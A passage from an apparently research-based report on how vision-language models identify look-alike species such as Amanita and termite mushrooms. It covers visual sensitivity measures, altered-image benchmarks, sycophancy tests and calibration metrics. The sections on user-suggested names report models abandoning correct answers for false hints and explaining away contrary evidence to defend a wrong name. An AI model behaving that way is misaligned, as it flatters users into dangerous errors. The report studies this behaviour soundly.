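| Shapes, average | 31.0% | 48.8% | 47.2% |
| Tail shape | 10.4% | 32.1% | 23.5% |
| Bill length | 71.0% | 71.8% | 86.0% |

The rows can't be compared because the number of options varies between features, which changes the chance of guessing correctly. InternVL3's score on tail shape is about what random guessing would give with nine or ten options, and worse than guessing if there were fewer.

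The high score on eye colour may not be evidence that a model inspects the photo either. Gemini 3.5 Flash beat InternVL3 on all 15 other colour questions but scored almost 35 points lower on this one. If most of the birds have black eyes, a model that answers "black" whenever it is unsure will score well without looking closely.

Qwen2.5-VL scored lower than InternVL3 on colours (40.4%), patterns (45.1%) and shapes (29.3%), yet it named the species more accurately, both in multiple choice and with free answers. It apparently doesn't identify birds from a list of features that it can also report correctly. It may register the outline of a tail without connecting it to the word "notched", just as a model can register a species without having a name for it. A low score on these questions therefore shows that the model's statements about a feature are unreliable, but not that the feature plays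 no part in the identification.

Models do better on more conspicuous features. *KnowHal* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on properties such as colour and shape in 1,800 photos of subjects from ten fields, including sport and music. Doubao-Seed-2-Mini answered 91.8% of these questions correctly, Gemini 3 Flash 84.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 79.4%. The test favours the models, however, because another multimodal model wrote the questions from the photos and probably picked features that such models notice easily. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell to 35.9% when the question presented a false detail as fact. The next section covers misleading hints of this kind.

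### Measuring whether an answer depends on the photo

Even if a model can report that a mushroom has a ring, the name it gives may not depend on the ring. One way to test this is to hide the relevant part of the photo and see whether the answer changes. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* quantifies this with the Visual Sensitivity Index.

For each question, software first picks out the main noun, such as "spoon" in "Is there a spoon in the image?" One program then finds the spoon in the photo, another traces its outline, and the software heavily blurs that area. The model answers the question once with the original photo and once with the blurred version. Let p(t) be the probability that it gives to token t at the start of its answer to the original, and q(t) the probability of the same token with the blurred photo. The index is

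VSI = Σₜ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)],

a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the blur changes nothing.

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and "no" 0.05 for the original photo. If the blur moves these to 0.90 and 0.10, the index is about 0.02. If it moves them to 0.60 and 0.40, the index is about 0.33. The model would still answer "yes" either way, but the higher index shows that the spoon mattered much more in the second case. The paper counts an answer as insensitive if the index is below 0.05.

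The paper applied the measure to six open models on three tests, covering object presence, small visual differences, and charts and illusions. Between 40% and 97% of answers were insensitive, depending on the model and the test. The models did need the image as a whole. In a check of Qwen3-VL on 200 questions, about 42% of answers were insensitive to blurring only the relevant area, but only 6% were insensitive to blurring the entire photo.

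An insensitive answer can still be correct. For example, the model may reasonably guess that a blurred object next to a plate and a fork is a spoon. On the test of whether objects are present, Qwen3-VL got 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of its answers wrong and none of the most sensitive fifth. The pattern reversed on the test of small visual differences, with 15% wrong among the least sensitive answers and 25% among the most sensitive, so insensitivity is not a general sign of error.

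The worrying answers are insensitive, wrong and confident at once. The paper counted these within the least sensitive fifth for each model and test. An answer counted as confident if its token probability was above the model's median on that test, so even a model that gave every answer a low probability could have answers that counted as confident.

| Test | Wrong and confident, share of the least sensitive fifth | Share of all answers |
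|---|---|---|
| Charts and illusions | typically 25–30% | about 5–6% |
| Small visual differences | 10–25% | 2–5% |
| Whether an object is present | 5–15% | 1–3% |

The last column is the middle one divided by five. The real totals are probably higher, because far more than a fifth of the answers were insensitive and the count stops at the first fifth.

Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 were all insensitive, confident and wrong on the same 11 questions. In the six examples that the paper shows, each model gave its wrong answer a probability above 0.99, and some of these answers were that a clearly visible object was absent. More generally, models tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between pairs. Someone who checks a doubtful identification by asking a second chatbot may therefore get the same wrong answer, and the agreement will make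 that answer look more reliable.

None of the tests involved species, and the largest model had 32 billion parameters. The method would also need a change before it could test whether a model uses a diagnostic feature, such as the ring on a mushroom's stem. For the question "What species is this mushroom?", the software would blur the whole mushroom. A low index would be alarming, but a high one would show only that the model had used some part of the mushroom, which might not be the ring.

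### Familiar objects with an altered part

A more direct test is to change one part of a familiar object and ask the model about that part. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used image generators and code to make pictures such as a three-legged bird, a five-legged puma and an Adidas logo with four stripes. (This is not the Vo team cited in earlier sections.) People checked the images and rejected any that were poor or debatable. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

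Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the original images correctly. Their average accuracy on the altered images was 17.05%. In 75.7% of cases they gave the answer that is normally true of the object, such as four legs for the puma. Their accuracy on the altered animals was only 2.1%.

Linear probes on vision encoders could tell the leg counts apart with 95% accuracy, so information about the extra leg was available to the models. Asking the models to double-check their answers or to rely only on the image helped very little. Removing the background helped more, raising average accuracy to 38.1%, which suggests that a familiar scene encourages the models to give the usual answer.

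The average of 17% combines very different tasks, including chessboards with a missing piece and optical illusions. Some are also hard for people, whose accuracy under time pressure ranged from about 45% to 96%. A model can also miscount for reasons unrelated to what it learned about pumas. But if poor counting were the main problem, the errors would be scattered over many numbers instead of clustering on the usual number.

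Newer models have improved unevenly on this test. The best of the five models in 2025, o4-mini, scored 20.3%. ByteDance's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) lists 21.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 28.0% for GPT-5.2, 50.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 77.4% for its own Seed2.0 Pro. Because the test images are public, a developer could have trained a model on similar pictures, and a high score would then be weaker evidence of how the model performs on objects that the test doesn't include.

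In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a larger test with new images. They made 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They kept most of the numbers small so that counting itself would be easy. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, chose each count from four options. Their average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People who saw each picture for a few seconds scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these scores are based on majority votes of 25 people, which hide individual mistakes.

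Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones, where two open models, Gemma 4 (64.6%) and Qwen3.8 (62.1%), did better. Of the wrong answers on the altered pictures, 77% were the usual number. A model's accuracy on ordinary photos can therefore be a poor guide to how closely it inspects them, since knowing what a rabbit is like is enough to answer correctly.

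Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off for these tests, but many current chatbots reason before they answer. Turning reasoning on in four open models raised accuracy on the altered pictures by only 3.8 points on average. Warning the models that some images had been altered and that they should count only what they saw added 4.3 points across all 16 models.

Two further experiments suggest where the error arises. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy rose by 4.3 points. In two models whose internal workings they examined, attention to those parts was higher when the answer was correct, by 35% in Qwen3-VL and 20% in Gemma 3. (Attention is the weight that a model gives to each token when it processes the others.) Artificially increasing this attention raised average accuracy in the 14 open models by 3.3 points. These gains are small,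 so shifting attention corrects only a minor share of the mistakes.

Another retest produced a similar drop. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on original images to 46.7% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 70.7% to 46.6%. These results are harder to interpret because the questions first reminded the model of what is normally true, so the wording may have caused part of the drop.

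It is uncertain how much of this applies to look-alikes. A five-legged puma contradicts nearly everything a model has learned about pumas, but a ring on a white mushroom is normal for an Amanita, so a model should be less likely to disregard it. On the other hand, an extra leg is far easier to see than a ring, and the question about the puma specifies where to look, while a request for a mushroom's name does not.

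*CounterCount* found that models overlooked missing parts much more often than added ones. They gave the object's usual number of parts 64% to 67% of the time when a part was missing, compared with 22% to 36% when there were extra parts. Identification often depends on the absence of a feature. A typical termite mushroom, for example, has no ring. If the same tendency affects species identification, a model that has settled on "Amanita" from the general look may report a ring on a bare stalk.

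### What an explanation is worth

Chatbots often support a name with a list of features. A reply that calls the white mushroom a termite mushroom might mention its white cap, pale gills, ringless stalk and long root. A language model could write this list from the name alone, even though it reads like a description of the photo. If the base of the mushroom is still in the soil, the photo can't show the root, so that detail must come from the model's training.

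A reader who checks a chatbot's list of features against the photo may find most of them correct even when the identification is wrong, because look-alikes share most of their features. Suppose the photo shows an Amanita, but the chatbot calls it a termite mushroom and lists six features, five of which the Amanita shares. The only error is the claim that the mushroom has no ring, and the ring is what distinguishes the two. A study that scored explanations by the share of accurate statements would rate this one highly, so it would need to score the distinguishing feature separately.

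*Finer* (Kim and Ji, 2024), an early study of explanations in fine-grained identification, found that models which could describe a photo well in general terms had trouble giving accurate, detailed features of the narrow category it showed. The models could draw on more of their knowledge when given the category's name as text than when given its picture. It is therefore plausible that models recall many of the features in an explanation from the name, which is already in the text when they write the explanation.

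The altered pictures test more strictly whether a stated feature is present, because the usual answer is false there and can't have been read from the image. *CounterCount* also had models complete a sentence with the number of parts they saw, without options to choose from. In 39.3% of these completions, the models gave the usual number. They reported the remembered feature instead of the pictured one, even though the question was about that feature. The rate could be higher or lower in explanations that chatbots write unprompted.

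The evidence is less clear on whether the written name itself makes recall more likely. When Vo, Dang and colleagues added the subject's name to the altered images, for example the word "Adidas" above the four-striped logo, accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names in the question with general words, such as "animal" for "parrot", and the results barely changed, evidently because the models had recognised the parrot from the picture. Together, these results suggest that most of the errors come from recognising the subject in the picture, and that a written name adds slightly to them.

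A model can also adjust the facts to fit the name it has given. Gemini 3.8 Flash misidentified Quesma's brown roll-rim as a shiitake and attributed the soil around it to buried wood. Buried wood is possible, but Gemini used it to explain away evidence against the name, which would probably make the identification more convincing to an inexperienced reader.

A user can partly separate reading from recall by asking about the feature in a new conversation, without mentioning a name: "Is there a ring on this stalk?" If the answer contradicts the earlier explanation, at least one of them is wrong. If the two agree, the feature is more likely to be there, but the user still doesn't know whether it had any effect on the name. (A later section covers prompts that make a model check features before it names anything.)

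### Removing the ring

To find out whether a feature affects the name the model gives, an experimenter has to change only that feature. For the mushroom pair, the experimenter starts with a photo of *Amanita exitialis* in which the ring is clearly visible and the cup is hidden in the soil, then edits out the ring and fills the gap with plain stalk. The experimenter asks the model the same question about each version, in separate conversations so that the first answer can't influence the second.

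The editing needs care because image generators also tend to produce the usual version of an object. When Vo, Dang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five circles in its logo, they often got the usual four. A generator asked to remove a mushroom's ring might leave a trace of it or change the gills as well, so somebody has to compare the original and edited photos closely before using them in the test.

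If the model must choose one of the two names, there are four possible pairs of answers.

| With the ring | Without the ring | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Amanita | Termite mushroom | The ring affected the name |
| Amanita | Amanita | Other evidence was enough, or the model overlooked the removal |
| Termite mushroom | Termite mushroom | The ring was visible but didn't prevent the wrong name |
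| Termite mushroom | Amanita | Chance, or a flaw in the edited photo |

A change from "Amanita" to "termite mushroom" would be expected if the model uses the ring, but it doesn't prove that, because the edit may have altered something else, such as the texture of the stalk. To test for this, the experimenter can make a control edit that changes an equally large area of the stalk below the ring, leaves the ring intact, and then ask again. Suppose that removing the ring changes the name in 20 of 50 photos and the control edit changes it in 8. Then the ring accounts for a change in about 12 of the 50, or 24%, and the other 8 changes come from editing the photo at all or from random variation between answers.

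An answer of "Amanita" for both photos is harder to interpret. The model may have identified the species from the cap and gills, without needing the ring. It may also have answered as if the ring were still there, as the results on missing parts suggest. Asking whether the edited photo shows a ring helps to decide between the two. If the model answers no but still identifies the mushroom as "Amanita", it detected the change and relied on other features. If it answers yes, it is reporting a ring that was removed from the photo.

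The same follow-up question, asked with the original photo, can distinguish between two answers of "termite mushroom". If the model answers that there is no ring, it has failed to detect the ring. If it confirms the ring, it has detected it without changing the identification, perhaps because it never learned that a ring is evidence against most termite mushrooms. Better photos might help with the first failure but not the second.

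In the last pair, the model gives the correct name only after the ring is removed. Using the ring to identify the object would not explain this result, which should be rare. If it is common, the edits may be faulty, or the model's answers may vary too much for one reply per photo to be useful.

Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, so it is better to ask many times than once. If removing the ring from the photo cuts the number of "Amanita" answers from 18 out of 20 to 11 out of 20, that would suggest the ring affects the answer, although "Amanita" is still the most common one. With an open model, the experimenter can read the token probabilities directly. The Visual Sensitivity Index uses these probabilities. If the probability of "Amanita" falls from 0.90 to 0.60 when the ring is removed, the ring mattered, even though the model still gives the same name.

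The experimenter should also add a ring to photos of the termite mushroom. Models detect added parts more readily than missing ones, so a model might respond to an added ring but not to a removed one. Testing only removal would then suggest that the model can't detect rings, while testing only addition would overstate how reliably it checks for them.

A model that reacts to the ring may still misidentify mushrooms. Rings can be missing from Amanitas, and a few termite mushrooms have one. Once the ring is gone and the cup is still underground, the photo doesn't show enough to tell the two apart. A model that switches from a confident "Amanita" to an equally confident "termite mushroom" has used the ring but given it far too much weight. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test without forcing a choice, and record whether the model becomes less certain and whether it changes the name.

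The edited photo can also test the model's explanation. If the explanation still mentions a ring on the bare stalk, that detail came from the name or the mushroom's general look. If the explanation no longer mentions a ring but the name stays the same, the model probably did read that feature from the photo, but the name didn't depend on it.

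## How a name suggested by the user changes the answer

People who photograph a mushroom often already have a name in mind and include it in their question. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives in to a user's mistaken view. In one example from *PENDULUM* (2025), a test of sycophancy on images, two models correctly counted three football players in a photo, then changed their answer to two when the prompt mentioned two players.

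### A false hint and a damaged photo

Yu and colleagues added false hints to their identification questions, such as saying that the bird "seems to be a black-footed albatross". In other runs, they left the question unchanged and degraded the photo instead. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy, with blur and noise at the strongest levels tested.

| Photos and question type | Original | False hint | Blur | Noise |
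|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, multiple choice | 74.0% | 63.0% | 64.3% | 65.6% |
| Birds, yes or no | 71.5% | 28.7% | 65.6% | 67.5% |
| Aircraft, multiple choice | 94.8% | 82.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Aircraft, yes or no | 89.6% | 51.4% | 61.7% | 77.7% |
| Dogs, multiple choice | 96.7% | 92.5% | 82.9% | 81.7% |
| Dogs, yes or no | 94.5% | 53.1% | 78.4% | 82.8% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that language can override visual evidence more effectively than image damage can. This holds for the yes-or-no questions, but on multiple choice the hint did about as much harm as strong blur for birds and aircraft, and much less harm than blur for dogs. InternVL3 shows a similar pattern. Turning the background of the dog photos grey lowered either model's score by less than two points.

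A score of 28.7% is far below chance, so the hint must often have led the model to the wrong answer rather than just making it unsure. For instance, the hint may have named the same wrong species as the question.

Yu and colleagues' explanation is that a hint enters the model as language, which puts it closer to the final answer, since that is also text. Blur weakens the visual evidence, but the language model still has to interpret what is left. Multiple choice offers some protection because the right name is on the list and the model can compare it with the hinted one.

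The hint also misled Qwen2.5-VL about things it otherwise recognised almost perfectly. On Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects and animals, the hint lowered multiple-choice accuracy only from 99.7% to 98.4%, but yes-or-no accuracy fell from 97.8% to 50.8%, a drop that unclear photos can't explain.

### Fish and their look-alikes

A yes-or-no question already contains a name, so it doesn't need a separate hint. In *FishNet++*, Khan, Radwan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when that name belongs to a similar species. Their benchmark has 99,556 photos of 17,393 kinds of fish, with boxes around the fish and 706,426 marked points on eyes, mouths, fins and other parts. It also has written descriptions of 35,133 species, which GPT-4o condensed from reference sources such as FishBase.

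Naming the fish was very hard for all the models. GPT-4o was right 17.9% of the time on species with at least three photos and 1.2% on rarer ones. Qwen2.5-VL, the best open model on the more common species, scored 6.2% and 0.2%. On the more common species, GPT-4o's answer was in the right genus 34.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL's 18.2%.

Khan and colleagues used separate tasks to investigate why Qwen2.5-VL misidentified fish. Without any photo, the model could translate between common and scientific names for only 3.6% of the fish, compared with 40.0% for the birds in CUB-200-2011. It drew an acceptable box around the fish 91.5% of the time, but located the eye correctly only 27.1% of the time. A detector trained on the benchmark scored 95.2% and 44.7% on the same two tasks. The model could find the fish but was poor at finding the parts that distinguish species. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's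 photos raised its accuracy on the more common species from 6.2% to 37.0%.

In the yes-or-no task, the model received a photo and had to answer whether a named species was in it. Khan and colleagues chose the wrong names either at random or from the species that a CLIP encoder placed closest to the correct one.

| Wrong names | Yes to the right fish | Yes to the wrong fish | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
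| Random | 81.4% | 32.9% | about 74% |
| Similar species | 56.4% | 65.2% | about 46% |

With similar species, Qwen2.5-VL could no longer tell the right name from the wrong one. It did slightly worse than a coin toss, accepting the wrong name more often than the right one. Khan and colleagues describe it as mostly answering yes, but counting right and wrong names together, it did so almost as often with random species (57%) as with similar ones (61%).

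The two rows may not be strictly comparable. The question about the right fish should be the same in both, but the share of yes answers differs by 25 points, so the photos or wording probably differed too. The result for similar species is poor even without that comparison.

### False details and firm statements

A question can also contain a false detail instead of a false name. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FINER* (unrelated to Kim and Ji's *Finer*), asked InternVL3.5 yes-or-no questions that each contained one error, so the correct answer was always no. The simplest named a single object that wasn't in the photo. Others placed the error among more and more true details. Accuracy fell from about 80% on the simplest questions to about 20% on the most detailed ones, and from about 58% to 15% on a second photo collection. The true details seem to have drawn the model towards yes, though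 the kind of error also varied, which may explain part of the drop.

Open questions can have the same problem. Someone who asks "What is this white mushroom without a ring?" has told the model that there is no ring. Xiao and colleagues also wrote "what" questions that gave an object one wrong attribute, and counted a model as correct only if it handled both the true and the false version. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 58.2% of the time on one collection and 49.6% on the other.

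Newer models also change their answers to match false statements. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) took image questions that each model had answered correctly and asked them again with a wrong answer in the prompt. The table shows how often three of the five models switched to the wrong answer.

| How the prompt presented the wrong answer | GPT-5.4-Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
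|---|---|---|---|
| As a plain statement | 78.9% | 60.4% | 30.8% |
| With a claim of authority | 51.0% | 52.3% | 17.5% |
| As the user's belief | 30.3% | 35.8% | 12.3% |
| As the user's firm conviction | 17.9% | 14.4% | 9.7% |

The questions covered clocks, mathematics, social stereotypes and pathology images, but not look-alike objects. The models did worst on the pathology questions, which were all yes-or-no. On average, they gave in to the wrong answer in their written reasoning in 63.6% of those cases, and in 71.1% when the wrong answer came as a reply to the model's own correct one. Across all subjects, Grok 4.2 was much harder to sway in a follow-up message than in the first one, so arguing with a chatbot doesn't always make it more compliant.

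### When a hint deserves some weight

A chatbot can be right to change its answer when the user suggests a name, because the suggestion is usually real evidence. The user may have seen the whole mushroom or owned the coin for years.

Suppose the photo alone makes an Amanita 90% likely and a termite mushroom 10% likely, or odds of 9 to 1 for the Amanita. A friend who is right about such pairs 80% of the time calls it a termite mushroom. That opinion should multiply the odds of a termite mushroom by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds for the Amanita fall to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. The same calculation gives the other values in this table.

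| Friend's accuracy | Amanita, if the photo alone gives 90% | Amanita, if the photo alone gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 60% |
| 80% | 69% | 27% |
| 95% | 32% | 7% |

With the less informative photo, a sensible model should switch to the friend's name even at 80%. (The calculation assumes that the friend's mistakes are unrelated to whatever makes the photo misleading. For look-alikes that is optimistic.)

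Some evidence supports this second reading. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave Claude 5 and GPT-5.6 models text questions along with a wrong answer from a source, and the prompt stated how accurate that source had been in the past. The models followed the source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. It made little difference whether the user would see the reply or only a private grader would, which is evidence against the idea that the models were simply trying to please the user.

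Models that resisted users' suggestions also missed some corrections, because half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. Shapira and colleagues still conclude that models give an unsupported claim from a user more weight than it deserves.

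Other results fit the first reading better. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked Qwen2.5-VL about the colours of simple shapes. Out of 49 pictures that it had judged correctly, it followed a false written hint on 43. When the hint came with a warning that it was an earlier annotator's suggestion and might be wrong, the model still followed it on 43. With the warning, though, the number of wrong answers that didn't mention the hint fell from 39 to 5. A chatbot may therefore mention the user's guess in its explanation without having checked it.

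The Caltech-101 result is also hard to reconcile with careful weighing of the evidence. The same evidence should count equally in both question formats, but the hint barely affected answers in one format and made them much worse in the other.

In some cases the model may have no firm answer of its own. *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter, 2026) paired chest X-rays with reports that didn't match them. Four older open models never reported a contradiction. Further tests on one of them, InternVL2, found no sign of a correct answer that it had failed to report, and it still reported almost no contradictions when the option "inconclusive" was removed. Eldagla and colleagues interpret this as unresolved uncertainty. They didn't check how well the models could read X-rays, so inability to read them may explain much of the result.

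### Testing hints of known reliability

The two readings predict different results when an experimenter controls how reliable the hint is. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, ran a similar experiment on six open models. Each model had to estimate the position of a marker on a ruler. A picture showed the marker with varying amounts of blur, and a sentence gave its position as a range of varying width. In the critical trials, the picture and the sentence indicated slightly different positions.

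The standard rule for combining two measurements weights each by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. If the picture is accurate to about 0.1 and the sentence to about 0.2, the picture should get 100/(100 + 25), or 80%, of the weight.

All six models gave the picture more weight when the rule required it, but they adjusted too little. The weight changed by 11% to 82% of the required amount, depending on the model. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence. A model that seems to give the picture 30% of the weight may therefore be copying the text most of the time and reading the ruler otherwise. The models respond to reliability, as the second reading predicts, but many of their answers don't use the picture at all.

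Identifying a mushroom is a different task from reading a ruler. To test look-alikes, an experimenter could use photos of Amanitas and termite mushrooms, some with a clearly visible ring and some without, and record the probability the model gives each name. The prompt would then add a name from a source described as right 50%, 80% or 95% of the time. The suggested names should actually be correct at the stated rate.

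If the model treats the hint as evidence, the probabilities should move roughly as in the table above, and the 50% source should have no effect. If the model responds mainly to the wording itself, even the 50% source will shift the answer, and a sentence that only mentions the name, such as "I read about termite mushrooms yesterday," might shift it too.

The hint should contain only the name, because a model that changes its answer after learning something relevant isn't being sycophantic. *Pander Score* (2026) screens out prompts that introduce new evidence for the same reason. The experimenter also has to measure how far the probabilities move, not just whether the name changes. *BASIL* (2025) found that pressure from a user can accidentally push a model that revises its probabilities too little closer to the rational answer.

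### "Is this a chanterelle?" or "What is this?"

"Is this a chanterelle?" suggests a name and asks for a yes or a no, the format in which false hints did the most damage. The fish results suggest that a yes may be weak evidence. Qwen2.5-VL answered yes to 56.4% of the right names and 65.2% of the similar but wrong ones, so a yes multiplies the odds that the name is right by 56.4/65.2, or 0.87. If the same rates applied to mushrooms, a picker who was 50% sure of a chanterelle before asking should be 46% sure after a yes. With the rates for random wrong names, the picker should be 71% sure, but the 46% figure is more relevant because a picker's wrong guess is usually a look-alike.

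Most people would take the chatbot's yes as independent confirmation. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that even a perfectly logical user makes this mistake, because a reply shaped by the user's own guess looks like new evidence.

"What is this?" avoids the problem. If the chatbot comes up with "chanterelle" by itself, the agreement means something, although both may have relied on the same orange colour and funnel shape. The open question doesn't make the model better at identification, as the 6.2% on fish shows, and it still assumes that the photo is good enough to settle the name. (A later section covers how wording affects whether a model declines.)

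A user who leaves out the name can still report other details, such as the mushroom's smell or whether it grew on wood, without saying which mushroom these details suggest. Someone who has already mentioned chanterelles should ask in a new conversation.

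## Where stated confidence comes from and how to measure it

A user who asks "What is this?" without suggesting a name still has to decide how far to trust the reply. Signs of the model's confidence include the reply's tone, a percentage given on request, the token probability of the name, and how often the model gives the same name when asked again. These signs can disagree, and any of them can be far from the model's real accuracy.

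### Tone, percentages, probabilities and repeated answers

Most users see a chatbot's confidence only in its tone. "This is a white termite mushroom" sounds more certain than "This looks like a white termite mushroom", but neither sentence gives a number to compare with the model's accuracy. A user can get one by asking "How sure are you, from 0 to 100?" The model then generates the number token by token, just as it generated the mushroom's name.

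Token probability comes from the calculation that produces the name. It can be misleading for open questions, because a model may divide its probability between several names for the same thing. If it gives "termite mushroom" 0.45 and "Termitomyces", the scientific name of the group, 0.40, each answer looks doubtful even though they total 0.85. Researchers often avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions and comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D.

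Agreement between repeated answers can be measured without access to the model's internals. A tester asks the same question 20 times in separate conversations and counts how often each name appears. If the model gives "termite mushroom" a probability of 0.55 and "Amanita" 0.40, the first should appear about 11 times and the second about 8. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, describe refinements of this method, such as grouping answers by meaning or altering the input slightly between attempts, and note that the extra answers take a lot of computing. (This is not the Xiao team behind *FINER*.) Repetition also can't expose a consistent error, because a model that has learned to call every white mushroom a termite mushroom will give that name all 20 times.

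*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compared token probability with stated confidence in four language models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3. The models answered 1,000 text-only, multiple-choice factual questions. In a separate step, each model rated its confidence in its own answer on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probability did, but they helped to predict when a model would decline to answer, even after controlling for token probability. The models' internal activity just before the answer held more information about confidence than either measure.

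### From 100 identifications to a calibration score

Suppose a chatbot identifies 100 mushrooms, states 90% confidence each time and gets 60 right. Its confidence is 30 percentage points higher than its accuracy. With only 100 photos, that accuracy is uncertain. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.096, or about 10 points, so the true accuracy is probably between 50% and 70% and the gap between 20 and 40 points. With 25 photos, the margin would be about 19 points. The calculation assumes the photos are independent, so ten pictures of one mushroom shouldn't count as ten identifications.

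Most models state different levels of confidence for different answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) handles this by sorting the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and averaging the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|.

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf_b is the average confidence of all answers in the bin. If the chatbot also names another 100 mushrooms at 55% confidence and gets 50 right, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175. Because the formula uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

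The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome,

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. In the first example, each of the 60 right answers adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each of the 40 wrong ones adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is 0.33. A model that answered "50%" every time would score 0.25, which is better. With a stated confidence of 60%, the chatbot would score 0.24, the best it can do with a single number for all 100 photos. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the 30-point gap.

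Lowering the stated confidence from 90% to 60% brings the ECE to zero but doesn't help anyone find the 40 wrong names. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The chatbot in the example scores 0.5 whether it states 90% or 60%, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

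Real models can show the same combination. *VL-Calibration* reports that on CLEVR, a test with computer-drawn shapes, the open model Qwen3-VL-4B had an ECE of only 0.025 but an AUROC of 0.517. The model was right 92% of the time, so a constant high confidence nearly matched its average accuracy but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration after training, has the same limit. The developer divides the model's internal scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. If two candidate names have scores of 3 and 1, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Dividing both scores by 2 changes the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27. The right constant can greatly reduce the ECE, but as Kumaran and colleagues explain, it doesn't change the order of the answers or the AUROC.

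Quesma's mushroom test, described earlier, gives a rough AUROC for species identification if we count a request for more evidence as low confidence and no request as high confidence. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores about 0.75 and GPT-6 Astra 0.56. These figures cover only poisonous species, and we can't calculate an ECE from the test because a request for another photo doesn't express confidence as a percentage.

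### A good average can hide a bad group

A model can be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident about look-alikes. Suppose it identifies 1,000 objects with 90% confidence each, and 200 of them have close look-alikes.

| Photos | Number | Correct | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy objects | 800 | 780 | 97.5% | 90% |
| Objects with look-alikes | 200 | 120 | 60% | 90% |
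| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is zero because all the answers fall into one bin, where average confidence equals accuracy. The model is overconfident by 30 points on the look-alikes but slightly underconfident on the larger, easier group, and the two errors cancel out in the average.

Calibration also depends on the mix of species. If 90% of the white mushrooms in a forest are termite mushrooms and the rest are Amanitas, a model that calls them all termite mushrooms at 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated but wrong about every Amanita. In a forest with equal numbers of each, the same model would be 40 points overconfident. A test of look-alikes should therefore report calibration separately for each true species and each name the model gives. At 60% accuracy, about 400 photos per group would reduce the margin of error to 5 points.

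Qwen3-VL-4B's calibration varied greatly with the type of question. On A-OKVQA, a set of common-sense questions about everyday photos, it was right 83.6% of the time, with an ECE of 0.022. On the difficult problems in MathVision, its accuracy was 17.1% and its ECE was 0.794. Testing its confidence only on everyday photos would not have revealed how poorly calibrated it was on the MathVision problems.

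### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common tests reward guessing. The usual scoring gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model gives "termite mushroom" a 55% chance of being right, that answer earns 0.55 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

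Their proposed solution is to state a confidence target, t, in the question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

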